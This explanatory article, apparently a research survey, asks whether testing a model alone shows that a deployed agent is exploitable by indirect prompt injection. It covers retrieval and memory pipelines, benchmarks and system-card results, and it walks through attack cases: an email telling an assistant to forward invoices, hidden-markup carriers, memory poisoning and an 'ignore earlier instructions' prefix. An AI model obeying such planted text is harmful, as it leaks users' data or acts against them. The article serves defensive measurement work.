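# Can testing a language model on its own show that a deployed agent is exploitable?

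## Models, retrieval, memory and what "exploitable" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a given run, it can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, and any documents the surrounding software has added. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a request to search a mailbox, send a message or run a script. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context as text.

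This design creates a security problem because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. An email that an agent summarises may contain sentences that an attacker wrote in the hope that the model would treat them as orders. Many researchers test for this by placing this attack text directly in the context and recording whether the model obeys. In a deployed agent, the attack text has to reach the context through other parts of the system. These components determine which text the system stores, which stored text the model sees, and which of the model's actions take effect. How much a test of the model alone shows about the agent therefore depends on them.

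### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model's training stops at some date and normally leaves out a company's private files, so many systems fetch relevant documents when they receive a question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Facebook AI Research team in 2020. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases, an offline phase that builds an index of the documents and an online phase that answers queries from it.

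Indexing begins with ingestion. Web pages and emails arrive full of formatting code, and the software may clean them first. The benchmark in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) includes two such steps, stripping out HTML and Markdown markup and normalising Unicode (converting unusual characters to standard ones), because attack text can hide in markup and unusual characters. The software then cuts each document into chunks. According to Mu and colleagues, large chunks scatter the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. A database stores the vectors.

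Now an employee asks how to file a travel claim. The embedding model turns her question into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that picks candidate documents, scores the chunks by how close they lie to it. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity score runs from −1 to 1, and the retriever keeps the K chunks with the highest scores. To be retrieved, a planted document therefore has to score higher than the K-th best legitimate chunk. That threshold changes with the question and the other contents of the store. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who cannot read the store does not know the threshold. Some retrievers compare words instead of vectors (BM25 is the standard method), and many systems combine the two.

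A reranker, which is slower and more exact than the retriever, then compares the question with each candidate and reorders the list. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole sequence with three numbers. The retriever orders all N documents in the collection, the reranker reorders the top n, and the model receives only the top k of the reordered list, with k ≤ n ≤ N. The paper sets n to 10 and k to 5, so the model never sees a document that the retriever ranks eighth and the reranker ranks sixth.

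The software then has to fit the chosen chunks, the question and the standing instructions into a limited space. Palanisamy and colleagues treat this context construction as a separate point of vulnerability, since ordering and truncation affect which evidence the model can use. For example, a chunk can rank high enough to be included but have its last paragraph cut off. After this step, the model answers or calls a tool.

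In the simplest systems, retrieval happens once, before the model starts. In systems that *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) calls agentic RAG, retrieval is a tool. At each step the model chooses whether to search, reason, call another tool or stop, and it uses the result in making its next choice. The model may therefore write a search query halfway through the task, so a tester who knows only what the user typed cannot tell which documents will be retrieved.

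### Agent memory

When a session ends, its context disappears. Mishra and colleagues call this context the agent's short-term memory, and they call a store that outlasts it long-term memory. Suppose an employee tells her assistant on Monday that clients should always get invoices as PDFs, and a memory system saves a note of this. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks the assistant to send the March invoice to a client. The memory system searches its store, finds the note and adds it to the context, which contains nothing else from Monday. The assistant then attaches a PDF.

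Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this into two lines. Let M be the memory store, U the input in the first session and U′ the input in a later one. W is the function that writes memories, R the one that retrieves them and G the model that generates the response y:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The first line takes whatever the writer extracts from Monday's session and adds it to the store. The second line produces Thursday's response from Thursday's request and whatever the retriever finds in the updated store.

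Systems differ in which component saves memories. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish tool-based memory, where the model issues a command to save something, from external managers such as Mem0, where a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. This matters for security testing because an external manager can save attack text even if the assistant's own model never issued a command to save it.

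They also differ in what they store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) runs five memory systems through the same cycle, in which the system retrieves memories before a session and writes new ones after it ends. Between them, the five keep extracted facts, linked notes, graphs of entities and relations, and layered stores. A single write can involve extracting, merging or rewording text, so what is later retrieved may differ from what anyone typed. An attack can still survive this process. According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the stored version need not be a verbatim copy as long as it keeps the meaning relevant to the attack. Yang and colleagues therefore search the store for exact, transformed and fragmentary traces of the attack text. A search for only the original wording would miss the last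 two.

### Indirect prompt injection, and two ways to test for it

In an indirect prompt injection, the attack text reaches the model through data it reads, such as an email or a web page, while the user's own message is harmless. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the subject, traced the problem to how applications use models. A model inside an application receives text retrieved from elsewhere and can call other programs, so an attacker who controls some of that text can affect a user remotely.

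Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search a shared mailbox and send messages. An outsider who appears to be a supplier emails the company with a question about invoicing. In one paragraph of the email, the outsider instructs any AI assistant that reads it to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The mailbox holds many thousands of other emails.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) is a real counterpart. According to Chang and colleagues, it used a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks the attack into parts, many of which concern the system around the model. The email arrived through the ordinary mail channel and stayed in the mailbox until RAG brought it to the model. The secrets then left through Markdown (a plain-text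 formatting code) and a Teams proxy.

To test the mailbox case in isolation, a tester pastes the supplier's email into the model's context as though a search had returned it, adds a harmless request, such as for a summary, and checks whether the model writes a command to forward invoices. The test uses no mail server or index, and the sending tool is often a dummy. Testers have good reasons to work this way. The most obvious is that any failure they see comes from the model.

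In an end-to-end test, the tester sends the same email from an outside account to a working copy of the company's system, where the mail filter and indexer process it like any other message. Test users then ask typical employee questions, some about invoices but most about other things. The tester counts a success only if an invoice arrives at the outside address.

Many published tests lie between these two. Chang and colleagues list several set-ups that keep some retrieval but make its outcome almost certain: the user asks about the "latest email" and the tester has made the malicious one the latest, the collection contains a single malicious text, or the user's question has to include special trigger words. Yin and colleagues describe another, the frozen context, in which the tester takes the list of documents that a system retrieved before the attack, replaces one with a version that contains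 the attack text, and runs the model on that list. The neighbouring documents are realistic, but the tester assumes that the retriever would still have selected the altered document, even though the alteration changes the text that the retriever scores.

### Attack success rate

Most such tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal, as the study defines it. That definition can vary even within one paper. *MIND* (2026), which is about a defence for agent memory, uses the name for three rates. The first is the share of retrieval operations that return poisoned memories. The second is how often those memories influence the agent, counting only successful retrievals. The third is the share of test questions answered wrongly for any reason, so an agent that makes ordinary mistakes would score above zero even without an attacker.

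*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the malicious instruction is in the memory store, even if it has no later effect. Its "retrieval success rate" measures how often the agent's later response follows the instruction, counting only cases where the write succeeded. Yang and colleagues use the same term for the share of later sessions in which poisoned content is retrieved from memory. They count sessions where the agent retrieves the content but ignores it, and their denominator includes runs in which the system never stored it. Equal retrieval success rates in the two papers would therefore measure different stages of an attack over different sets of trials.

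### A weakness and an exploitable system

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Most definitions in the glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the United States standards institute, describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. They don't settle whether anyone can do so in a particular installation. An overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, adds that a vulnerability causes harm only when a capable attacker has a path to it.

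CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) sets out the idea most clearly. This guidance, from a working group that the American cybersecurity agency supported, gives software suppliers a standard way to declare that a known vulnerability does not affect their product and to state the reason. Suppliers can give one of five reasons. Two are that the faulty component or the faulty code is absent. The other three are that the faulty code is present but the product never runs it, an attacker cannot control it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack.

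The guidance gives Heartbleed and EternalBlue as examples. Heartbleed was a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never called the faulty function and were not vulnerable. EternalBlue was a flaw that attackers could reach through Windows file sharing. A product that contains it is still safe if the relevant network ports are disabled and the user cannot enable them, or if the port is open but behind a firewall that is part of the device and that the user cannot change. In all of these cases, testing the component on its own would correctly find the flaw, even though the product is safe from it.

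A model that obeys attack text in an isolated test has a weakness in this sense. The mailbox assistant might nonetheless be unaffected, for instance if its index takes in internal mail only and no outsider can get text into it by another route. The comparison has limits, though. CISA reserves the last of its five reasons for protections that completely prevent exploitation by known methods and that neither attacker nor user can switch off, and it warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program onto a path that it does not normally take. A similarity ranking offers nothing so firm. The email that loses to other documents for today's question may win for tomorrow's, or the attacker may send a better one. (The guidance also leaves attacks that chain several vulnerabilities out of its scope, and CISA's page for the June 2022 document now marks it as archived.)

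Building a model into a larger system can also introduce vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, observes that they can arise as late as deployment. For example, a model that only writes summaries can obey an instruction to forward invoices and do no damage, because it has no means of forwarding anything. If someone then connects it to a mail account, obeying the same instruction can send the invoices out.

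A statement about exploitability therefore needs more detail than one about weakness. It must specify whether an attacker with stated access can cause a stated harm in a stated system under realistic use. Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for rating software flaws, covers much of this detail. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists its exploitability measures as where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what conditions must already hold, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take part. In the case of the supplier's email, roughly speaking, the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, needs no account at the company, and depends on an employee asking a question that brings the email up. These measures can't be filled in for a model on its own, because it has no mailbox and no employees using it.

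### Storage, selection, compliance, effect

The supplier's email can cause harm only if four things happen in order. The same four apply, with small changes, to attack text that passes through memory.

| Stage | Attack text in a mailbox | Attack text in agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The index holds a chunk that still contains the attack text | The memory system saves the text, or a reworded version with the same meaning |
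| Selection | Retriever, reranker and context construction bring that chunk to the model | A search in a later session returns the saved entry to the model |
| Compliance | The model writes a command to forward invoices | The model acts on the entry as if it were the user's own wish |
| Effect | Permissions and mail rules let the message out, and the invoices leave | The action passes the same controls and does the damage |

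Storage and selection together make up reach, the arrival of the attack text in the context. The probability of harm is then a product:

P(harm) = P(storage) × P(selection | storage) × P(compliance | storage, selection) × P(effect | storage, selection, compliance)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the cases that passed every earlier stage. The formula is the chain rule of probability. It assumes that harm by this route requires all four stages, but not that the stages are independent. Yin and colleagues use the same logic for RAG, where an attack can succeed in the model's answer only if its document got past the retriever and then the reranker. Pulipaka and colleagues define success in a memory attack as the product of three yes-or-no indicators, for writing, retrieval and use.

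In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends 100 poisoned emails, and the index takes in 90. The retriever and reranker pass 18 of those to the model, which follows the instructions in 12. The company's mail rules stop 9 of those 12 attacks, so three succeed, a success rate of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.667 × 0.25 = 0.03. Testing the model on its own measures only the third factor, 0.667.

It may not even measure that factor correctly, because the factor is the model's rate of compliance with the emails that the retriever selects, not with all emails. Suppose that half of the attacker's emails are relevant to what employees ask about, and that the retriever selects all of these and none of the others. Suppose also that the model obeys 90 per cent of the relevant emails and 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. A tester who pastes in every email finds compliance of 50 per cent, and multiplying that by the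 selection rate of 50 per cent gives 25 per cent. The true figure, if storage and effect are certain, is 45 per cent, because the retriever selects the emails that the model tends to obey. If the model instead tended to obey the irrelevant emails, the same calculation would overstate the danger.

The formula covers one attack text and one query, but in real use an email that stays in the index can be selected again with every question anyone asks, so the probability of harm over a month can be far higher than for a single query. Memory also complicates the order of the stages. For the supplier's email to plant a false preference in the assistant's memory, the mailbox search must first retrieve it for the model in some session, and in a tool-based system the model must then issue the command that saves the preference. The text must pass through storage, selection and compliance just to enter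 memory, then through selection and compliance again in a later session before any invoice moves.

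## What a test with the attack text already in context measures

An isolated test begins at the compliance stage, so the tester has to write whatever the rest of the system would have supplied.

### The procedure

In the mailbox example, the tester writes a context that includes the supplier's email, the request for a summary, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and descriptions of the search and send tools. The tester formats the simulated search result like real mail-server output. A placeholder marks where an outsider could have written something. The tester replaces it with an attack text, runs the model and saves the reply.

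Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same context can produce an ordinary summary on one run and a forwarding command on the next. Testers therefore repeat the run or reduce the randomness. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word.

Scoring is easy if the attacker wants a particular tool call, since a short program can look for a send command with the outside address in it. Free text is harder to score, and some testers ask a second model to judge it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) advises against this for prompt injection, because an attack text that takes over the tested model may also take over the judge.

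The tester also needs a control run with harmless text in the placeholder. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that a model can call the attacker's chosen tool even when the context contains no attacker instructions. The experimenters had given each model two tools, one that the user needed and one that the attacker wanted, and they added two more to prevent such accidental calls. Without a control, a tester would count these calls as successful attacks. If a model forwards invoices in 12 per cent of runs with the attack text and 3 per cent without it, the attack text accounts for only 9 percentage points.

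To state what the test estimates, let c be a context with an empty placeholder, a an attack text, and p(a, c) the probability that the model does what the attacker wants when a fills the placeholder in c. The share of successful runs estimates p(a, c). If the tester uses a set A of attack texts and a set C of contexts, the reported rate estimates the average

(1 / (|A| |C|)) Σ p(a, c), summed over every a in A and c in C.

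A test with the attack text already in context measures how often the model complies with these texts, in these contexts, once the text has reached it. More runs make the estimate more precise. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000. But even 10,000 runs of one badly written email are little evidence of how the model would respond to a better one.

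### How much of the agent is running

In the simplest isolated test, the tester writes one fixed prompt and scores one reply. Other tests let the model take several steps or give it working tools.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the tools. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the text of one review is an instruction to book an appointment. *InjecAgent* assumes that the agent has already called the review tool correctly and received this reply, and scores what the agent does next. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. An attack meant to do direct harm succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. An attack meant to steal data succeeds if the agent first calls a tool that fetches private data and then sends the data to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up the fetching tool's reply.

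The set-up also gives the attacker accurate knowledge of the tools. About 30 per cent of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked a detail the tool required, such as the currency for a Bitcoin sale. Zhan and colleagues filled in the missing details, because a call that failed without them would not show that the agent had resisted. This is right for measuring compliance, but an outsider who has never seen the tool's documentation might well omit similar details.

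Their main success rate also leaves out replies that were malformed or repeated the user's tool call. A model that garbles half its replies can therefore score as badly as one that never does, although it would carry out half as many attacks. (The paper gives the rate over all replies too.)

GPT-4, prompted to write out its reasoning before each action, complied with the attacker's instruction in 24 per cent of cases. Adding a standard line before each instruction, telling the model to ignore everything earlier, raised the rate to 47 per cent. The same line cut Claude 2's rate from 11.4 to 3.4 per cent. Both models are long out of date, but the result illustrates how much a compliance rate depends on the exact wording tested.

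Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo with working tools in a simulated office workspace, Slack, travel agency and bank, all filled with invented data. The agent receives a task, such as paying a bill, and decides which tools to call, and its calls change the simulated accounts or inboxes. A program then compares the environment before and after the run to check whether the money moved or the email was sent. The first version paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals from the same environment, for a total of 629 cases. The benchmark now has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

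Reach is still close to certain. Every user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the designers use this list to put the attack text where those calls will read it, so an agent that does its job properly will come across it. The data for a task also runs to at most about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are few other items the agent could read instead. In the mailbox example, this would be like asking the assistant to read one supplier's latest message in an almost empty inbox.

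An agent can still miss the attack text because it calls the wrong tool, or it can read the text, try to obey and fail. AgentDojo's attack success rate therefore partly reflects the agent's competence. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggested that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. For this reason, the benchmark can also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

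| Test | What the tester fixes | What happens during the run | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed prompt | The whole context, including the attack text | The model writes one reply | The reply contains what the attacker wanted |
| InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues | The user's request, the first tool call and the poisoned tool reply | The model chooses its next action, or its next two for data theft | The model calls the attacker's tool, and for data theft also sends the data |
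| AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues | The task, the environment's contents, and an attack text on the task's path | The model chooses tools over several steps, and the tools run | The simulated environment ends up as the attacker wanted |

The frozen context described earlier is close to InjecAgent on this range, but with realistic neighbouring documents.

### The case for isolation

End-to-end testing takes many runs to measure how a model responds to an attack. Suppose the mailbox search brings up a planted email for 2 per cent of employees' questions. To watch the model respond to it 100 times, a tester needs about 5,000 questions, each put to a working copy of the mail system. An isolated test, with the email already in context, needs only 100 runs of the model. The gap matters more as models improve, because a weakness that appears in one reading out of 200 would appear in one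 question out of 10,000. A small end-to-end test would probably miss it, and the tester might conclude that the model resists the attack when the search had rarely retrieved the email.

Testing models in isolation also makes comparisons fair. Two models in working agents may write different search queries and so read different emails, whereas in an isolated test both read the same text. A tester can also repeat the test when a new version comes out. If the model follows the attack's instructions, the tester knows which component failed. When an end-to-end run causes no harm, the tester still has to find out whether the index dropped the email, the reranker ranked it too low, the model ignored the instructions or a mail rule blocked the result.

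Placing the attack text directly in context is also the cautious choice. A company can seldom be sure who can get text into its index, and the index changes every day. Next month someone may connect the assistant to a public web form. If the tester assumes that attackers will reach the model, the result doesn't depend on a retrieval ranking that may not last. Retrieval researchers similarly use direct placement as an "ideal" baseline.

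Placing attack text directly in the context is cautious about delivery, because it assumes the attacker can get the text there. But if the attacks are weak, the test can still make the model look safer than it is. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist them and still fall for new ones.

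### b3, a benchmark of single moments

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of testing the model alone. Its argument is based on the fact that a model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software has to send the complete context each time. A tester who has that context can therefore recreate one moment of an agent's run without building the agent.

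They call such a moment a threat snapshot. It consists of a description of the agent and its state, the full context before any attack, a function that inserts the attack text, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. They argue that benchmarks simulating whole agents mix the model's weaknesses with ordinary software faults, such as badly set permissions. These benchmarks are also laborious to build, which limits how many kinds of threat they can cover.

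The benchmark, b3, has ten snapshots. In six, the attack text arrives through outside data, and in the other four the attacker types it into the chat. One snapshot starts after a legal assistant's search for witness-testimony precedents has returned a poisoned court filing. Another starts just after the user has asked the first question of a new session with a personal assistant whose long-term memory already contains a poisoned entry. The attacker wants this assistant to talk only about Winnie the Pooh, and the scoring function measures how close each sentence of the reply comes to that subject. The attack text has already been stored and selected when these tests begin.

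Each snapshot comes in three versions. L1 has minimal security instructions. L2 has a more careful system prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless data around the attack text. L3 is L1 with a second copy of the same model added as a judge.

To get strong attacks, Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into a game. They recruited 947 players, assigned each of them one of seven models, and showed them a score after every attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75 out of 100. The researchers ran these successful attacks again on all seven models and kept the seven best for each snapshot and level, 210 in total. A model under test then faces 21 attacks in each of the 30 snapshot versions, five times over, so a full evaluation takes only 3,150 scored outputs. Its vulnerability score is the average

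V = (1/|T|) Σ (1/|A_i|) Σ (1/N) Σ s_k(a, i, ℓ)

where T is the set of snapshot versions, A_i the attacks for snapshot i, N the number of repeats, and s_k(a, i, ℓ) the score on the k-th repeat of attack a at level ℓ. The three sums run over the versions, the attacks and the repeats.

Across 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier, reasoning before answering generally lowered the score, except in the smallest models. Without reasoning, model size made no meaningful difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, the reverse of what Debenedetti and colleagues saw in 2024, although the two most capable models ranked 8th and 14th.

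The scoring gives partial credit, so a score of 0.34 does not mean that 34 per cent of attacks succeeded. For the legal assistant, the score averages how closely the recipient and body of the model's email match what the attacker wanted. Scores also depend heavily on which attacks the researchers kept. The 210 attacks they chose averaged 0.56 across models, while the weaker set they released publicly averaged 0.18. To compute their 95 per cent confidence intervals, they resampled the repeated scores for each attack but kept the list of attacks fixed, so the intervals don't account for the choice of attacks.

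The rankings held up better than the absolute scores. Leaving out the scores of attacks on the models they were written for did not change the overall order. When the researchers built ten new snapshots and had a model adapt the attacks to them, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the old one (1 would mean an identical order). As a control, they had the model adapt these attacks back to the original snapshots, and the correlation was only 0.57. They take this as evidence that attack quality matters more to the ranking than the choice of snapshots. The comparison between commercial and open-weight models remains uneven, because commercial models often come with their provider's own filters, which outsiders can't remove, whereas the researchers ran the open-weight models without such filters.

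Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, which is that a snapshot can show what a poisoned document does to the model but not how likely a given RAG system is to retrieve it. They also did not measure how well the models do their normal work, and they leave how an attack spreads beyond a single step to later research.

One proposal for attacks with several steps is to make a snapshot of each step and use the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, because other routes to the same harm may exist. However, the lowest score can overstate the risk from the chain itself. If two necessary steps each succeed half the time, independently, the lowest score is a half, but the attack succeeds only a quarter of the time.

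### Results in developers' system cards

Large AI developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Opus 5 card covers attacks hidden in tool results. For coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface), Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks over many attempts. For browsing, professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them, wrote attacks that reached the models through screenshots or page text. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards.

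| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The columns use different attacks, so a higher figure under browser use doesn't prove that browsing is more dangerous. But the models' ranking also changes between columns. Sonnet 5 is the most resistant of the four in coding and browsing but only third in computer use. Mythos 5 is almost level with Opus 5 in coding but about eight times as easy to attack in the browser. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, varied even more. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, none of 200 attempts on it succeeded in a coding environment, so a tester who looked only at coding would have called it safe. In a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success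 in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent.

The success rate is also much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt is the better guide to the risk from an attacker with one chance, and the rate per scenario is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

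The browser test comes closest to a deployed product. Anthropic ran 129 environments inside the software of Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. With "auto mode" on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any environment. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The results without safeguards apply to a configuration that no customer has, since Cowork always runs at least the probes. Even this test did not measure whether an attack would reach the model, because Anthropic selected the environments to ensure that the model always viewed the attack.

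Anthropic calls the threat model behind these adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker can tune its attacks on the test scenarios and has many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each try. The coding test was slightly less permissive, since Shade had tuned its attacks on earlier models. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus model so far in every setting it tested. The tests support this comparison between models well, but they were not designed to estimate how often an attack on a customer's agent would succeed.

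OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that Astra is the company's most robust model to prompt injection to date. In OpenAI's internal tests of malicious instructions in third-party content, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell roughly eighteenfold. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, which makes an outside test more informative.

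Older tests had stopped being useful. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that GPT-5.5's system card in April 2026 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. By September, OpenAI had dropped its connector tests because recent models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic reports the same problem with most public benchmarks.

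Both companies now use attacks from a Gray Swan competition in which people tried to make agents leak data, delete files or move money. The attack text is in content that the agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, and rival models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Across 1,130 attacks, it estimates the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If every attempt had that same chance independently, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 38 per cent. The measured figure is much lower, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios and that repeated attempts keep failing in others.

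OpenAI reports a rate of 27.0 per cent for Sol, also over 15 attempts, and 8.5 per cent for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Its benchmark had 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition. Sol's rate is a third higher in one company's report than in the other's, but the two cards do not give enough detail to show how much of that difference comes from the extra attacks and how much from other differences in set-up. In both tests, the attack text had already reached the model.

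## How ingestion, retrieval and reranking change the measured success rate

Attacks usually succeed less often when a test includes ingestion, retrieval and reranking. In one case, the success rate drops to about a third of what it is when the attack text is already in the model's context. A few attacks succeed more often when the test includes these steps.

### Extraction and cleaning

Suppose the supplier's email has a Word file attached. Most systems run an extractor, a program that pulls text out of the file, and index whatever it returns, so the model doesn't see the page as a person would. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by planting marked text in the places where such files can hold it and recording which marks came through. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor returned text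 that a reader would not see, and in another 12, at least one dropped text that a reader would see. The same file can therefore add hidden attack text to one company's index but not to another's if they use different extractors.

Li's own attacks contain no instructions. In one example, a spreadsheet stores a budget total of 1,000,000 with a number format that makes Excel display it as $1,000, but common extractors return 1,000,000. Li tried five attacks of this general kind on eight chat assistants and coding agents, and at least one worked on each. A test that counts obeyed instructions would miss such failures, because the model correctly reports the text it received.

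Extraction can also remove information that a filter needs. A PDF can contain a sentence in white type or beyond the edge of the page, but that sentence looks like any other once an extractor converts the file to plain text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a classifier for detecting injected instructions, missed many of these instructions when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure scored 0.960 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

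The two researchers warn that this doesn't show how well the detector works on real documents. A model that used only word frequencies got a perfect score on the same test but failed their checks for accidental patterns in the generated files. Still, a guard's score on plain text applies only to a guard placed after the extractor, because one placed before it has more information to use.

Guo and Wei measured how much cleaning web pages changes the attack success rate. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. It uses five carriers, or parts of a page that can hold attack text: hidden spans and off-screen text, which are in the page's code but normally invisible to a reader; alt text, which describes an image; ARIA labels, which describe page elements to screen readers; and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. For each query,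 the system retrieves five passages by default and a model answers. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the answer followed an injected instruction.

| Carrier | No defence | Markup sanitised | Unicode normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
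| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Sanitising the markup cuts the success rate of hidden-span attacks by almost two thirds but doesn't affect zero-width attacks. Normalising the Unicode reduces the success rate of zero-width attacks but not hidden-span attacks, and neither step does much against attacks that use ARIA labels. A company that tested its sanitiser only on hidden spans would overestimate how well it stops the other attacks.

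The last column includes a third defence, a prompt that makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. It acts on the answer, not the index, so cleaning can't explain the whole fall from 24.9 to 4.7 per cent. Taking the better of the two cleaning steps for each carrier gives an average of about 10 per cent. If the steps don't interfere, the citation rule accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall.

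Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49 per cent were instructions in the ordinary visible text of a page. The supplier's paragraph about invoices is of this kind, and it contains nothing a sanitiser is designed to remove.

Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums. With fixed attack texts, the success rate was 22.7 per cent without defences and 12.0 per cent with sanitising. With adaptive attack texts, the rates were 28.9 and 15.8 per cent. Adaptive texts raised every rate but did not change the ranking of the defences.

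The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current models. They also don't show which stage stopped the attacks that failed, such as the nine in ten ARIA attacks that failed with no defence in place.

### Splitting, and an early end-to-end study

Cutting a document into chunks can break up the attack text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that this weakens many earlier attacks, but that the effect is hidden when the test documents are very short. In OpenRAG-Soc, changing the chunk size moved the success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, possibly because social media posts are already short.

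Splitting a document into chunks can also separate the words that get it retrieved from the words that carry the attack. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) saw signs of this in *Rag 'n Roll*, an early end-to-end study of RAG. Their question-answering system held 3,000 unrelated documents, a document with the correct answer to each of 119 questions, and an attacker's document with a false answer. When the attacker's document contained no text added to help retrieval, 19.3 per cent of responses gave only the false answer. The average was 18.3 per cent when such text was at the top of the document, where splitting could separate it from the false answer, and 27.4 per cent when it was beside the false answer.

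Even the better versions of most attacks settled at a success rate of around 40 per cent, and a higher rank in the search results did not guarantee success. The model, which De Stefano and colleagues describe as the last line of defence, often stopped the attack. Even without bait, an average of about two of the six passages it received came from the attacker's document, yet it frequently gave the correct answer or both answers.

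That finding is partly due to the collection, which had only one other document on each question, so the attacker's document had little competition for a place in the context. With six malicious documents in the collection, the attack success rate fell from about 60 per cent when there was one correct document to about 45 per cent when there were four.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

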